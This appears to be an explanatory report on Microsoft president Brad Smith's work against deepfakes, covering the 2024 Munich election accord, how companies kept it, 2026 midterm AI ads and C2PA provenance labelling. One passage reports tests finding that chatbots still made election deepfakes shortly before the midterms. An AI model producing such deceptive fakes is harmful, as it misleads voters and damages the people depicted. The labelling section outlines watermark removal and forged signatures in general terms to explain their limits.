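# Brad Smith's work against election deepfakes and abusive AI-generated content

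## Brad Smith, Microsoft and the harms from deepfakes

In February 2024, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, helped launch the Munich accord, a voluntary pledge by technology companies to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. In July 2024 he published a white paper that asked the US Congress for new laws against a wider range of abuse. His proposals combine the company pledge with technology for labelling where media come from and changes to criminal law.

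Smith's post lets him speak publicly for Microsoft, bring rival firms together and lobby governments. In 2024, for example, he urged the Senate Intelligence Committee to back a new fraud law, according to Neowin's *Microsoft President Brad Smith urges the US Congress* (2024). He still held the post in October 2026, when he called for global AI rules with an emergency brake for developers, as Revell's *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (2026) reported.

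A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. Microsoft also uses a broader term, synthetic content, for any media that AI generates or alters. Most synthetic content is harmless, and Microsoft sells tools for making it.

Smith illustrates how cheap deepfakes have become with videos of himself. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), which he published on the day of the Munich accord, he describes how researchers at the company's AI for Good Lab used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to make deepfakes of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin. He knows only a few words of either language, but the voice sounded like his and the lips moved correctly. Strangers would have had little reason to doubt the videos, though anyone who knew him would have been suspicious.

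Deepfakes cost so little to make because the developer has already paid to train the model. Training a model to imitate voices and faces takes a great deal of data and computing, but the developer does it only once. After that, a user needs only the finished product and some recordings of the target, and public figures usually have hours of recordings online.

AI-generated images have also improved quickly. Microsoft's *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content* (2024), a white paper with a foreword by Smith, compares images from eight versions of the image generator Midjourney, dating from February 2022 to December 2023. Each was given the same prompt for a photograph of a man running in a meadow. In one study the white paper cites, adults from the general population recognised a deepfake video as fake only 46% of the time, compared with 58% for middle school pupils and 80%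 for students at Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of AI research. In another, participants correctly told real images from AI-generated ones about 61% of the time, not far above guessing.

### Four kinds of harm

Microsoft sorts the harms into fraud, synthetic child sexual abuse material, deceptive election content and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Most of the white paper's figures date from 2023 and early 2024, but much newer figures are now available for fraud and child sexual abuse material.

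The most spectacular case is a fraud from January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of a multinational company got a message from someone posing as its chief financial officer in Britain. The employee then joined a video call with the supposed officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes that the criminals had made from publicly available video. The company lost $25 million. Microsoft concedes that such sophistication may not be the norm. To give a sense of scale, it cites the $2.7 billion that Americans reported losing to imposter scams in 2023. That total includes scams that didn't use AI, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from deepfakes.

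The FBI first put a figure on AI-related fraud in its report for 2025, which listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 a complaint. For all internet crime in 2025, AARP, which represents older Americans, gives FBI totals of $20.9 billion in losses and more than a million complaints, or less than $21,000 each. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of those losses, which helps explain why Smith talks so often about protecting seniors.

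The AI category is loose, though, and includes fake social media profiles and forged identity documents as well as cloned voices. Investment scams account for $632 million of the total. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI counted complaints that referred to AI and warned that the true number could be higher. That seems likely, since a person fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned.

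According to the white paper, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of suspected abuse, received 4,700 reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material in 2023. That was a tiny share of the 36 million reports of all kinds it received that year, but Microsoft's argument was about where the share was heading. The company argued that synthetic images, even those made without photographing a child, would overwhelm investigators and leave them unsure which pictures showed a real child in danger. Offenders were also using AI to make new images from old ones, which victimised the same children again.

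Reports involving generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 400,000 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. NCMEC's first figure for 2025, in *The Work Never Stops* (2026), was 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that anyone could act on. About half of the remaining reports have too little detail to show how AI was involved. About 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, while more than 145,000 concern users who ran an existing abuse file through an AI tool without typing a prompt. The increase therefore probably reflects both a real rise in abuse and a rise in what companies choose to report.

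Counting images avoids some of that trouble. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

The evidence on elections, where Smith's campaign began, is the thinnest of the four. Microsoft's main example is Slovakia. Two days before the vote in autumn 2023, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, one of the leading candidates, appeared to boast about rigging the election. He immediately denounced it as fake, but it came out during a 48-hour moratorium in which politicians and the media were supposed to stay quiet. His opponent won by five points. Microsoft accepts that nobody can attribute the result to the deepfake, but adds that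 the margin fell within the usual statistical error and that the effect "cannot be easily dismissed". This is a weak argument, because a margin within polling error is compatible with the recording having moved many votes or none.

However, Microsoft also reports that campaigns in India's 2024 election, in which more than 640 million votes were counted, used AI heavily, often for ordinary outreach. It reports no surge of realistic fakes that went viral and swayed voters in the European, French and British elections that summer.

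Intimate deepfakes directly harm the person shown, so recognising the harm doesn't require guessing how they affect other people's behaviour. In 2022, shortly before an election, a stranger sent Cara Hunter, a 24-year-old politician in Northern Ireland, a 40-second deepfake that appeared to show her in a sexual act. The clip spread widely. She received violent and sexual messages, and a man propositioned her in the street. She narrowly won her seat but expects the damage to her reputation to last for life. Her case fits a pattern that predates the current tools. In 2019 the firm Sensity AI found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those showed women.

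### Maker and distributor

In his Munich post, Smith wrote that the deepfake problem involves both companies whose AI can create realistic fakes and companies whose services let people spread them. He is open about Microsoft belonging to both groups. It hosts AI models on its Azure cloud platform, sells synthetic voice technology and offers image generation in Copilot, Bing and Microsoft Designer. It also runs LinkedIn and a large gaming network. Microsoft presents this dual role as an advantage because it gives the company a view of the whole problem. The role also gives Smith a commercial interest in where the law places responsibility, which matters when assessing his proposals.

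The tension became public in January 2024, when fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift went viral on Twitter. Reporters traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members were using Designer to make images of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. GeekWire's *Asked about Taylor Swift AI deepfake images* quotes Microsoft's reply that it was "currently unclear where these images originated" and reports that the company said it had strengthened its safety systems out of caution. Chief executive Satya Nadella told NBC that "this is alarming and terrible". Microsoft also said it had seen no evidence that Designer was involved, though it had changed the tool's text filters, according to Neowin's *Microsoft President Brad Smith outlines how it will fight "abusive AI-generated content"*.

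The reporting is good evidence that people were using Designer to make pictures of this kind. The claim that Designer produced the particular images of Swift remains unproven. Microsoft's change to the filters does not settle the question, because the company had reason to fix them whether or not the images came from Designer.

According to Microsoft, Designer had been labeling its images with data about their origin since late 2023. These labels help viewers recognize a fake, but they do much less for the person shown in a fake sexual image, who suffers whether or not anyone believes it is real.

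### The six-part plan of February 2024

On 13 February, nearly three weeks after the Swift images spread, Smith set out a six-part plan in Microsoft's *Combating abusive AI-generated content* (2024). He did not mention the images or the allegation that people had used Designer to make them.

The first part of the plan, called a strong safety architecture, covers the AI products themselves. It includes red teams that attack a system to find its weak points, classifiers that catch abusive requests before the model acts on them, blocks on certain prompts, automated testing and quick bans for abusers. The second part is provenance, a record of where a media file came from and how it has changed. Microsoft would back up this record with watermarks, which are signals embedded in the image or sound itself. Third, Microsoft would find and remove deceptive and abusive material on LinkedIn, its gaming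 network and its other consumer services. Smith said the company would protect free expression, but he did not think that principle should cover someone who fakes a voice to cheat an old person out of money.

Microsoft can do all of that more or less on its own, but the other half of the plan depends on other people. Smith promised to work with other companies, governments and civil society groups, drawing on experience such as the Christchurch Call, an international effort against violent extremist content online. He called for modernised legislation, though at this point he named no bill or offence and offered only to contribute ideas. The last part of the plan was public education, on the grounds that people who have learned to doubt what they read online must now learn to doubt video and audio as well.

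The plan's priorities are clear enough, but it is a weak commitment because Smith set no deadlines or numerical targets. An outsider would struggle to tell whether Microsoft had kept it.

### From the accord to the white paper

Three days later Smith was in Munich with an agreement among 20 companies. In his post, he sorted the accord's eight commitments into three groups. The first would make it harder to create deepfakes with legitimate tools, the second would improve detection and response, and the third would build transparency and public resilience. He wrote in the foreword to the white paper, on 30 July, that these three pillars had inspired the new work. The paper first describes the four harms, then goes through Microsoft's own measures under five of the six February headings. Its policy recommendations cover the remaining heading, modernised legislation, and follow the accord's order.

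| Aim of the accord, as Smith grouped it | Heading in the white paper | Main requests to lawmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Make deepfakes harder to create | Protect content authenticity | Mandatory labels on synthetic content; notice to users who are dealing with an AI system |
| Detect and respond | Detect and respond to abusive deepfakes | A federal deepfake fraud statute; updated laws on sexual imagery; action on election deepfakes; funding for groups that help victims |
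| Build transparency and resilience | Promote public awareness and education | Yearly best-practice guidance; research on provenance; education campaigns |

The white paper's requests to lawmakers closely match the Munich pledge except in the first row. In Munich, hindering creation meant both safety controls inside AI products and better labelling. The white paper's summary of its requests includes only labelling and disclosure. Microsoft describes prompt blocking, red teams and bans as things it already does, and the summary includes no legal duty on AI companies to do them. Under these proposals, the law would apply to people who misuse the tools, and to the tools' makers mainly through labelling requirements.

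Microsoft later adapted the paper for other governments. The UK version, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, uses British cases. *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content across the EU* groups its recommendations around children, women and older adults.

Smith also shifted his emphasis away from elections between February and July. In *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*, the post that launched the white paper, Smith (2024) wrote that the attention to election interference had been right but that other crimes needed "equal attention". He picked out three requests that he thought might have an outsized effect: the fraud statute, mandatory labelling, and updated laws on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. None of the three is specific to elections, though labelling might help voters.

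## The Munich accord: what companies promised and what followed

Smith helped launch the accord, but it is unclear how much of it he negotiated. In his post for Microsoft that day, he recalled that by late 2023 everyone seemed to agree that deepfakes needed a response, but too few people were doing enough, especially together. He wrote that the need for more urgency did as much as anything to start the joint work. He did not say who proposed or drafted the accord.

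Executives from eight companies announced the accord at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) credits the major platforms with helping to broker it. Mark Warner, who then chaired the US Senate Intelligence Committee, attended the launch, according to Smith's written testimony to that committee, *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries* (2024). Smith also promoted the accord in Munich on a panel that GZERO Media produced in partnership with Microsoft. He said the accord would not completely solve the problem but would help "manage this new reality" (GZERO Media, *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the ‘new reality’*).

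### What the companies signed

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that deceptively fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials or other key figures in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote.

This definition leaves out text, including text written by AI. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The definition also leaves out fakes made without AI, such as a real clip slowed down to make a politician seem drunk. The signatories acknowledged that these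 "cheapfakes" could do similar damage but made no specific commitment about them. The accord also exempts models intended for research or mainly for business customers. The business exemption is a large one for a company like Microsoft, which hosts AI models for other businesses.

Within those limits, the companies made eight commitments, which ran "through 2024":

1. Support technology that identifies realistic AI-generated images or certifies authentic content, and work toward attaching machine-readable information to what their models produce.
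2. Assess their models to understand how people might abuse them.
3. Seek to detect deceptive election content on their online platforms.
4. Seek to "appropriately address" what they detect, while protecting satire and other political expression.
5. Share best practices, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals when incidents occur.
6. Tell the public how they deal with such content, for instance by publishing their policies.
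7. Keep consulting civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support efforts to educate the public.

The accord's wording gives companies a lot of discretion. A company "seeking to detect" fakes has kept its promise even if it finds none, and if it does find one, it can respond by adding a label. O'Brien and Swenson point out that the companies did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes.

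Twenty companies signed at the launch, and the Munich Security Conference now lists 27. The seven that joined later were Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR. Three of the 27 are Microsoft and its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn. X, formerly Twitter, was a surprise signatory because Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, never joined.

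### The fake Biden robocall

Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received automated phone calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to try to discourage them from voting. The calls came a few weeks before the accord, but they fit its definition well and are a useful test of what it could have changed.

Whoever was behind the calls needed a tool to clone the voice and a phone network to deliver the recording. ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells voice cloning, was among the first signatories. If someone had made the recording with a signatory's tool after February, the accord would have applied to the tool's maker. The company had agreed to assess its model for abuse and to work toward attaching machine-readable information to the audio. It had also agreed to share what it learned with other companies and to explain its policies to the public. These commitments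 would not have applied if the tool was mainly for business customers.

The accord would have done little to keep deepfake phone calls from reaching voters, because its commitments on detection and response apply only to online platforms. No telephone carrier signed it. A voter who answers the phone hears only a voice and has no file to inspect for signs of AI.

The authorities had to deal with the calls instead. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, took methodical steps to find their source, according to Frazier's *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices in robocalls are illegal. That ruling doesn't cover the same audio on social media or in campaign advertisements (O'Brien and Swenson), so the accord's loose commitments still mattered there.

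### What Smith promised for Microsoft

Smith went further on Microsoft's behalf, repeating the pledge from his six-part plan to remove deceptive content from the company's services and promising to publish a policy explaining its standards. Microsoft would also let users appeal if they thought it had removed their posts by mistake, give candidates a web page for reporting deepfakes of themselves, and publish an annual transparency report with data on how it applied its policies.

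In February, Microsoft opened the reporting page it had promised. Smith told the Senate in September that candidates in national or federal elections could use it around the clock to report fakes on Microsoft's consumer services. Microsoft also advertised a deepfake reporting tool in its *Safeguarding the Philippine Elections with AI and Cybersecurity*.

It is harder to tell whether Microsoft removed fakes quickly, because Smith gave the Senate no figures for reports received, fakes removed or time taken. He described the company's work under the accord at length but mentioned neither the appeals process nor the transparency report. The first annual report was not yet due when he testified in September, so its absence does not show whether Microsoft kept that promise.

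Smith reported that Microsoft had held more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries, with more than 4,700 participants. Its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements", fewer than one for every hundred people reached. These figures measure effort but don't show whether anyone became better at spotting a fake.

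### Critics and the companies' reply

Critics objected to the accord's vagueness from the start. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told O'Brien and Swenson that the language was not as strong as one might have expected. By May, the Brennan Center, a voting and democracy think tank, was calling many AI companies' pledges "entirely unenforceable", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). Warner wanted the firms to "show us the beef" and wrote to the signatories asking for details.

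Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, replied that each company rightly had its own content policies and that the accord was no attempt to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". Looser terms probably did help to bring in companies as different as Microsoft and X, and a rule that forced every platform to take down every suspected fake would have removed some satire. But differences in content policy don't explain why the accord had no reporting requirements. Companies with different removal rules could still all publish how many fakes they found and what they did about them.

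Dave Leichtman, a director of corporate responsibility at Microsoft, told CyberScoop that "the proof is in the pudding" and that he hoped the Brennan Center would agree after the election that the companies had done a good job.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) examined three opportunities the companies had to report their progress. In response to Warner's letter of May 2024, 85% of companies gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website in September, and only 12 of the 27 responded when the Brennan Center asked in December. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments.

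Microsoft was one of six companies that responded every time, along with ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, OpenAI and TikTok. Its reports were among the better ones, though the reviewers found that every company made some claims with too little detail to earn full marks.

These grades are based on the companies' own reports, which the reviewers accepted as truthful without checking, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). A company that sent no report got the same grade as one that had done nothing, and missing reports accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings. Some companies may therefore have done more than their grades suggest, while a well-written account of weak work could have scored well. The review is strong evidence that the companies kept their transparency commitment poorly, but it did not measure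 whether the accord reduced the number of deepfakes or the number of people who saw them.

### The last 48 hours

On 18 September 2024, Smith told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the "most perilous moment" would probably come 48 hours before the presidential election (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). His main evidence was the fake recording of Michal Šimečka that spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election.

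Smith described the recording to the senators as part of a Russian operation. He said a Russian group made the audio and released it on Telegram through the private account of a Slovak official's spouse. On the same day, a senior Russian official accused the United States of plotting to steal the election, which the recording seemed to confirm.

The timing clearly helped the fake. De Nadal and Jančárik agree in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) that it went viral and that the moratorium amplified its impact. Kőváry Sólymos reports in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (2023) that tens of thousands of people heard it on social networks and through chain emails.

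But De Nadal and Jančárik call the idea that the deepfake swung the election "reductive". Šimečka's defeat looked like a sudden reversal because he had led in the polls, but the polls had probably understated support for his opponent, Robert Fico, all along, since many Fico supporters distrusted pollsters and would not talk to them. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Years of pro-Russian propaganda had made the audience receptive to such a recording. Prominent Slovak politicians also shared it, so its spread was partly domestic. De Nadal and Jančárik do not identify who made it.

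Smith's point about timing was reasonable, since a late fake leaves little time for a correction. But the Slovak case is a weaker guide to how much damage such a fake would do in the United States, where the media can report on a hoax right up to the vote. Warner thought the 48 hours after the polls closed could be just as dangerous, because false claims about a close count might undermine trust in the result.

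### Why a quiet year proves little

Smith testified that AI had been "less impactful than many had feared" in that year's elections, and that Microsoft had so far seen no impactful use of it in the American campaign. The Brennan Center later found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of any major election. But Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity* (2025) notes that Romania's Constitutional Court cited extensive use of AI when it annulled a presidential election over evidence of Russian interference.

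Frazier partly credits the AI companies for the quiet year. He cites safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies' own reports that people who tried to misuse their models had little success. Anthropic, for instance, found that less than 1% of conversations with its Claude models touched on elections, and that few of those broke its rules. But Anthropic's models don't generate images, audio or video, so these findings provide almost no evidence about deepfakes.

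There is no way to test what would have happened in 2024 without the accord, and there are other plausible reasons why deepfakes mattered less than people feared. One is that propagandists had other methods that worked. Smith's testimony describes a Russian group that staged a video of supposed Kamala Harris supporters attacking a supporter of Donald Trump, which received at least five million impressions. Another staged video, which falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run, reportedly got more than two million views in a week. If propagandists can reach that many people with a few actors and a camera, the shortage of deepfakes may reflect their preferences more than the companies' safeguards.

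Observers also miss fakes that travel through private messages. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that encrypted apps make the reach of disinformation hard to estimate, and the Slovak recording circulated widely on Telegram. A low count can therefore mean that companies stopped fakes, that few people made them, or that researchers didn't see them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many attempts each company blocked, how many fakes it removed and how many people saw them before removal. They would also need to compare signatories with companies that didn't sign. The accord did not require anyone to publish such data.

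### After 2024

The commitments lapsed at the end of 2024. The Munich Security Conference helped organise a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections in February 2025, but there is no sign that the signatories renewed their joint pledge before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (June 2026), 24 civil society groups were still asking companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections. They complained that several platforms had cut back their election programmes and were relying on user-written notes instead of professional fact-checking.

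Warner had already tried to revive the effort. On 16 March 2026, he wrote to 17 companies, including Microsoft, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He called the accord and similar voluntary efforts "imperfect" but among the only meaningful defences available. Several of the companies, including Midjourney, Reddit and Bluesky, had never signed the accord.

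Some of his requests would fill gaps in the accord. He wanted AI developers to write labelling requirements into their licences, so that the duty would extend to businesses that build products on their models. He also asked platforms to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, which would give researchers some of the data they lacked in 2024. But the letters had no legal force, and he could only say that he would welcome a public commitment.

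OpenAI and Anthropic each published plans for the midterms. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Microsoft had apparently not updated its election commitments by June. In March, Microsoft's election page still featured the Munich accord and its promises for 2024. Bernard notes that several companies had published their 2024 plans later in the year, so silence in June did not rule out a later announcement. It was still a marked change from 2024, when Smith was urging the whole industry to act. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* that senior Democrats in Congress warned technology firms in October about "backsliding" on election security.

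By then AI-generated campaign ads had become common. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 in May and at least 164 by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October the total was 220 ads costing $137 million, most of them from Republicans (Solender, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, 2026). The project says it undercounts, which makes sense because it finds ads partly through news coverage and AI disclaimers. Not every ad on its list is a deepfake; one in the New York governor's race, for example, used AI to show the Tooth Fairy running out of money.

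Many of the ads put real opponents in invented scenes. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon. In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, ran ads of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. It did not disclose that the ads used AI, and Georgia law didn't require it to. In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity's campaign for governor had a fake Josh Shapiro announce that the ad "was created with AI" before he talked about his political donations.

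Smith told the Senate he was worried about foreign governments releasing a fake at the last moment. These American ads came instead from campaigns and political groups that paid to show them weeks before the vote, often openly. Even if the accord had still been in force, a platform could have left most of them up. The Garrity ad is labeled as AI-generated, and many of the others could pass as satire, which the signatories had promised to protect. The accord would not have covered the television ads, because no broadcaster signed it.

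The AI tools did little to prevent deepfakes either. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that they consistently challenged election conspiracy theories raised by users but were still making election deepfakes shortly before the midterms. Most also failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio and video, even those they had made themselves.

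## Labelling where images, audio and video come from

Software can label a file by attaching a record of its origin when someone makes it. Viewers can then check the record instead of relying on a chatbot to guess from how the file looks or sounds whether it is a deepfake. The main technical standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft founded in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic, a company that makes software for verifying photographs. C2PA calls the records Content Credentials.

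### How Content Credentials work

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by Microsoft staff, describe how software creates and checks a credential:

1. The software computes a hash of the image, a short code derived from its data. Even a tiny change to the image produces a different hash.
2. It writes a record, called a manifest, containing the hash and statements about the file, such as which camera or AI tool made it, when, and how someone edited it.
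3. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. A digital certificate links that key to the signer.
4. The viewer's software checks the signature and looks for the certificate on a list of trusted signers. It then computes the image's hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

If everything matches, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed the image or its record since. A valid credential does not prove that the scene is real, because a campaign could stage a photograph and sign it.

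The statements in the manifest can also be false. Someone with full control of a PC can tamper with the signing software and get a valid signature on a made-up record. Young and colleagues therefore put the most trust in signing on secure servers. They consider phones easier to protect than PCs, because Android and iOS isolate apps from one another and can report whether someone has modified the signing app.

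### What happens to a campaign photograph

Suppose a campaign worker photographs a candidate at a rally with an app that signs each picture as she takes it. When she crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor adds the crop to the record and signs the new version, so a voter who checks the file can see both steps.

She then posts the picture on a social network that strips metadata, the descriptive information attached to a file. This removes the record without changing how the picture looks. A voter who checks the picture finds no record, as he would with most pictures online. Taking a screenshot also loses the record, because it creates a new file without one.

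An invisible watermark can sometimes help recover the record. Before publication, software encodes an identification number in the picture by slightly changing its pixels. A decoder can later read the number and use it to find a copy of the manifest in a database. If the social network removed only the metadata, the picture's hash will still match the stored manifest, and the voter can be as confident as before.

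If a viewer has a screenshot, or the network compressed the picture, the watermark may survive but the hash will no longer match. With only the watermark, the viewer has good reason to think the picture came from the campaign but can't tell whether someone altered it on the way.

Fingerprinting adds nothing to the picture. Software computes a compact code, the fingerprint, from the picture's rough appearance and searches a database for similar codes. The code usually survives resizing and other minor changes, so the search may find the original even from a screenshot. But someone has to inspect the match, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint, and two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

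Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a checker could get for a file that had all three protections and was signed on a secure server. Only 20 gave high confidence, and none of those relied on a fingerprint alone. In 16 of them, the file still had its valid manifest. In the other four, a watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash.

Some combinations are much more likely than others, so this does not mean that labelling works a third of the time. For now, the checker usually finds nothing, because most files never had a credential.

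### Forged and misleading labels

An attacker can also give a fake a false history, for example by removing an AI image's manifest and watermark, then signing it again with a stolen certificate and a claim that it came from a camera. The image will pass the check until someone reports the theft and the list of trusted signers changes.

Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly, with little damage to the image or sound. An attacker with access to a decoder can also learn how the watermark works by testing the decoder repeatedly, then add the watermark to other files. A public decoder therefore helps forgers as well as voters who want to check a picture.

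In a more worrying attack that requires no forgery, an opponent could use an AI editor to erase a piece of litter from the genuine rally photograph. The editor would correctly record the AI edit. If a social network then showed only an "AI" label, voters might conclude that the crowd was fake.

Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part changed, along with a small copy of the original. That would help a lot in this case, but only if the social network keeps the detailed record and people look at it.

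### What Microsoft built

Microsoft's work on provenance began with authentic media. A research team led by Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, built a prototype that would let people check whether anyone had tampered with a news report or video before it reached them. The technology later became part of the C2PA standard, and companies also began using it to label AI-generated images.

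Since the end of 2023, Microsoft has automatically attached credentials to images that users make with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model in Designer, Paint and its Azure service for businesses, according to Smith's white paper. Microsoft (2024) also named Bing Image Creator and Copilot in a reply to Senator Warner.

Since 15 May 2024, LinkedIn has displayed an icon on images and videos that carry credentials, according to Microsoft's *Report March 2025* (2025), filed under the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Users can click the icon to see where the file came from and whether AI helped to make it. The icon appears on genuine photographs as well as AI images, but only if the credential is still attached.

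Microsoft also built signing tools for people who wanted to prove that their own media were authentic. It announced the tools in November 2023 and promised them to political campaigns first (Microsoft, 2023). Smith promoted them again on the day of the Munich accord, which included a commitment to support provenance technology.

In April 2024 Microsoft extended the trial from American campaigns to European parties and to news organisations around the world (*Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections*, 2024). Participants got a web application for signing existing files and a phone app, developed with Truepic, for signing pictures and recordings as they made them. A third tool, a public website, let anyone check a file for credentials. Microsoft offered the tools free through 2024 but said that credentials alone were "not a panacea".

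It is hard to tell how much campaigns used the tools. Microsoft's September 2024 update, in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*, gives numbers for training sessions and advertising but not for campaigns that signed their media. The company's March 2025 report to the EU describes who could use the tools but not how many did.

Truepic gave signing technology to the Carter Center's observers at Venezuela's 2024 election, who used it to record verified media around the country. This shows that election monitors can use signed media in the field, but not that the signatures persuaded anyone.

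It is also unclear whether Microsoft's signing trial outlasted the 2024 elections. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI* still advertised Content Credentials to campaigns but did not say whether the trial tools were available. By August 2026, Microsoft had a public page where anyone could upload an image, audio or video file to check whether Microsoft's AI systems had made or changed it. Campaigns could not use this page to sign photographs.

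### Do platforms show the labels?

Young and colleagues give examples of how five platforms displayed an image made in Microsoft Designer, with credentials dated 17 February 2026. LinkedIn displayed its credentials icon automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to add one, which a person trying to deceive voters would not do.

The examples don't prove that the other four platforms ignored the credentials. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that it labelled images when it detected signals from other companies' image generators. TikTok reported that it read Content Credentials and used them to label AI content. In the 2026 examples the uploader had declared that the image was AI-generated, so it's unclear what would have happened without that declaration. The examples are also a small sample, and the platform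 with the automatic icon belongs to Microsoft.

Viewers see quite different labels for the same picture. Young and colleagues want C2PA to develop a consistent label design based on research. They left detailed user studies to later work, including studies of how people react when only some of the media they see have credentials.

Microsoft's researchers advise showing the public only high-confidence authentication results and leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators. That would prevent some false alarms, but people would get no answer about many pictures. It is unclear whether Microsoft will follow this advice in its products, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

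### What Smith wanted the law to require

In the white paper, Microsoft asked Congress to require providers of AI systems that create sophisticated audio and images to label their output with "state-of-the-art provenance tooling". The requirement would apply where technically feasible, with allowances for cost and for different kinds of media.

Microsoft wanted the law to refer to industry standards generally rather than mandate a particular one, though it gave C2PA as an example. Microsoft has an interest in that wording because it co-founded the leading standard. But there is also a good technical reason for flexibility. Young and colleagues report that C2PA does not yet cover every kind of media and that watermarking works poorly on purely black-and-white images.

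The white paper also proposed a ban on removing or tampering with provenance data with intent to deceive, and compared it to the law against removing a car's identification number. Microsoft endorsed Section 511 of S. 4443, Senator Warner's intelligence authorisation bill, and urged Congress to pass the section either in that bill or separately. The section would have penalised people who intentionally removed or tampered with the provenance data of AI content.

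The focus on intent protects people who innocently take a screenshot. But it would probably also exempt a social network that strips metadata from every upload for technical reasons, as in the rally example. Microsoft wrote that a labelling requirement is "ineffective" if platforms then strip the labels. A ban on deceptive removal doesn't solve that problem, so the law would also need to require platforms to keep the data.

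Provenance data can endanger a photographer who needs to stay anonymous. Microsoft therefore wanted people to be able to redact personal details while keeping the record of whether a camera or an AI system produced the file. It also asked for protection for whistleblowers and journalists. Microsoft has since released a prototype that hides the signer's identity while still letting others verify the file.

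### Labelling duties in California and the EU

California and the EU have adopted duties similar to those Smith wanted Congress to impose. According to the timetable Young and colleagues gave in January 2026, the main duties on AI companies began in August 2026, so they apply in December. California was still amending its law when they gave that timetable.

| | Duties due to apply by December 2026 | Duties due later |
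|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, audio and video their systems make or alter, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool | From January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data, keep it where feasible and show it to users; from 2028, new cameras and recorders must offer to add it |
| EU AI Act | AI providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible | |

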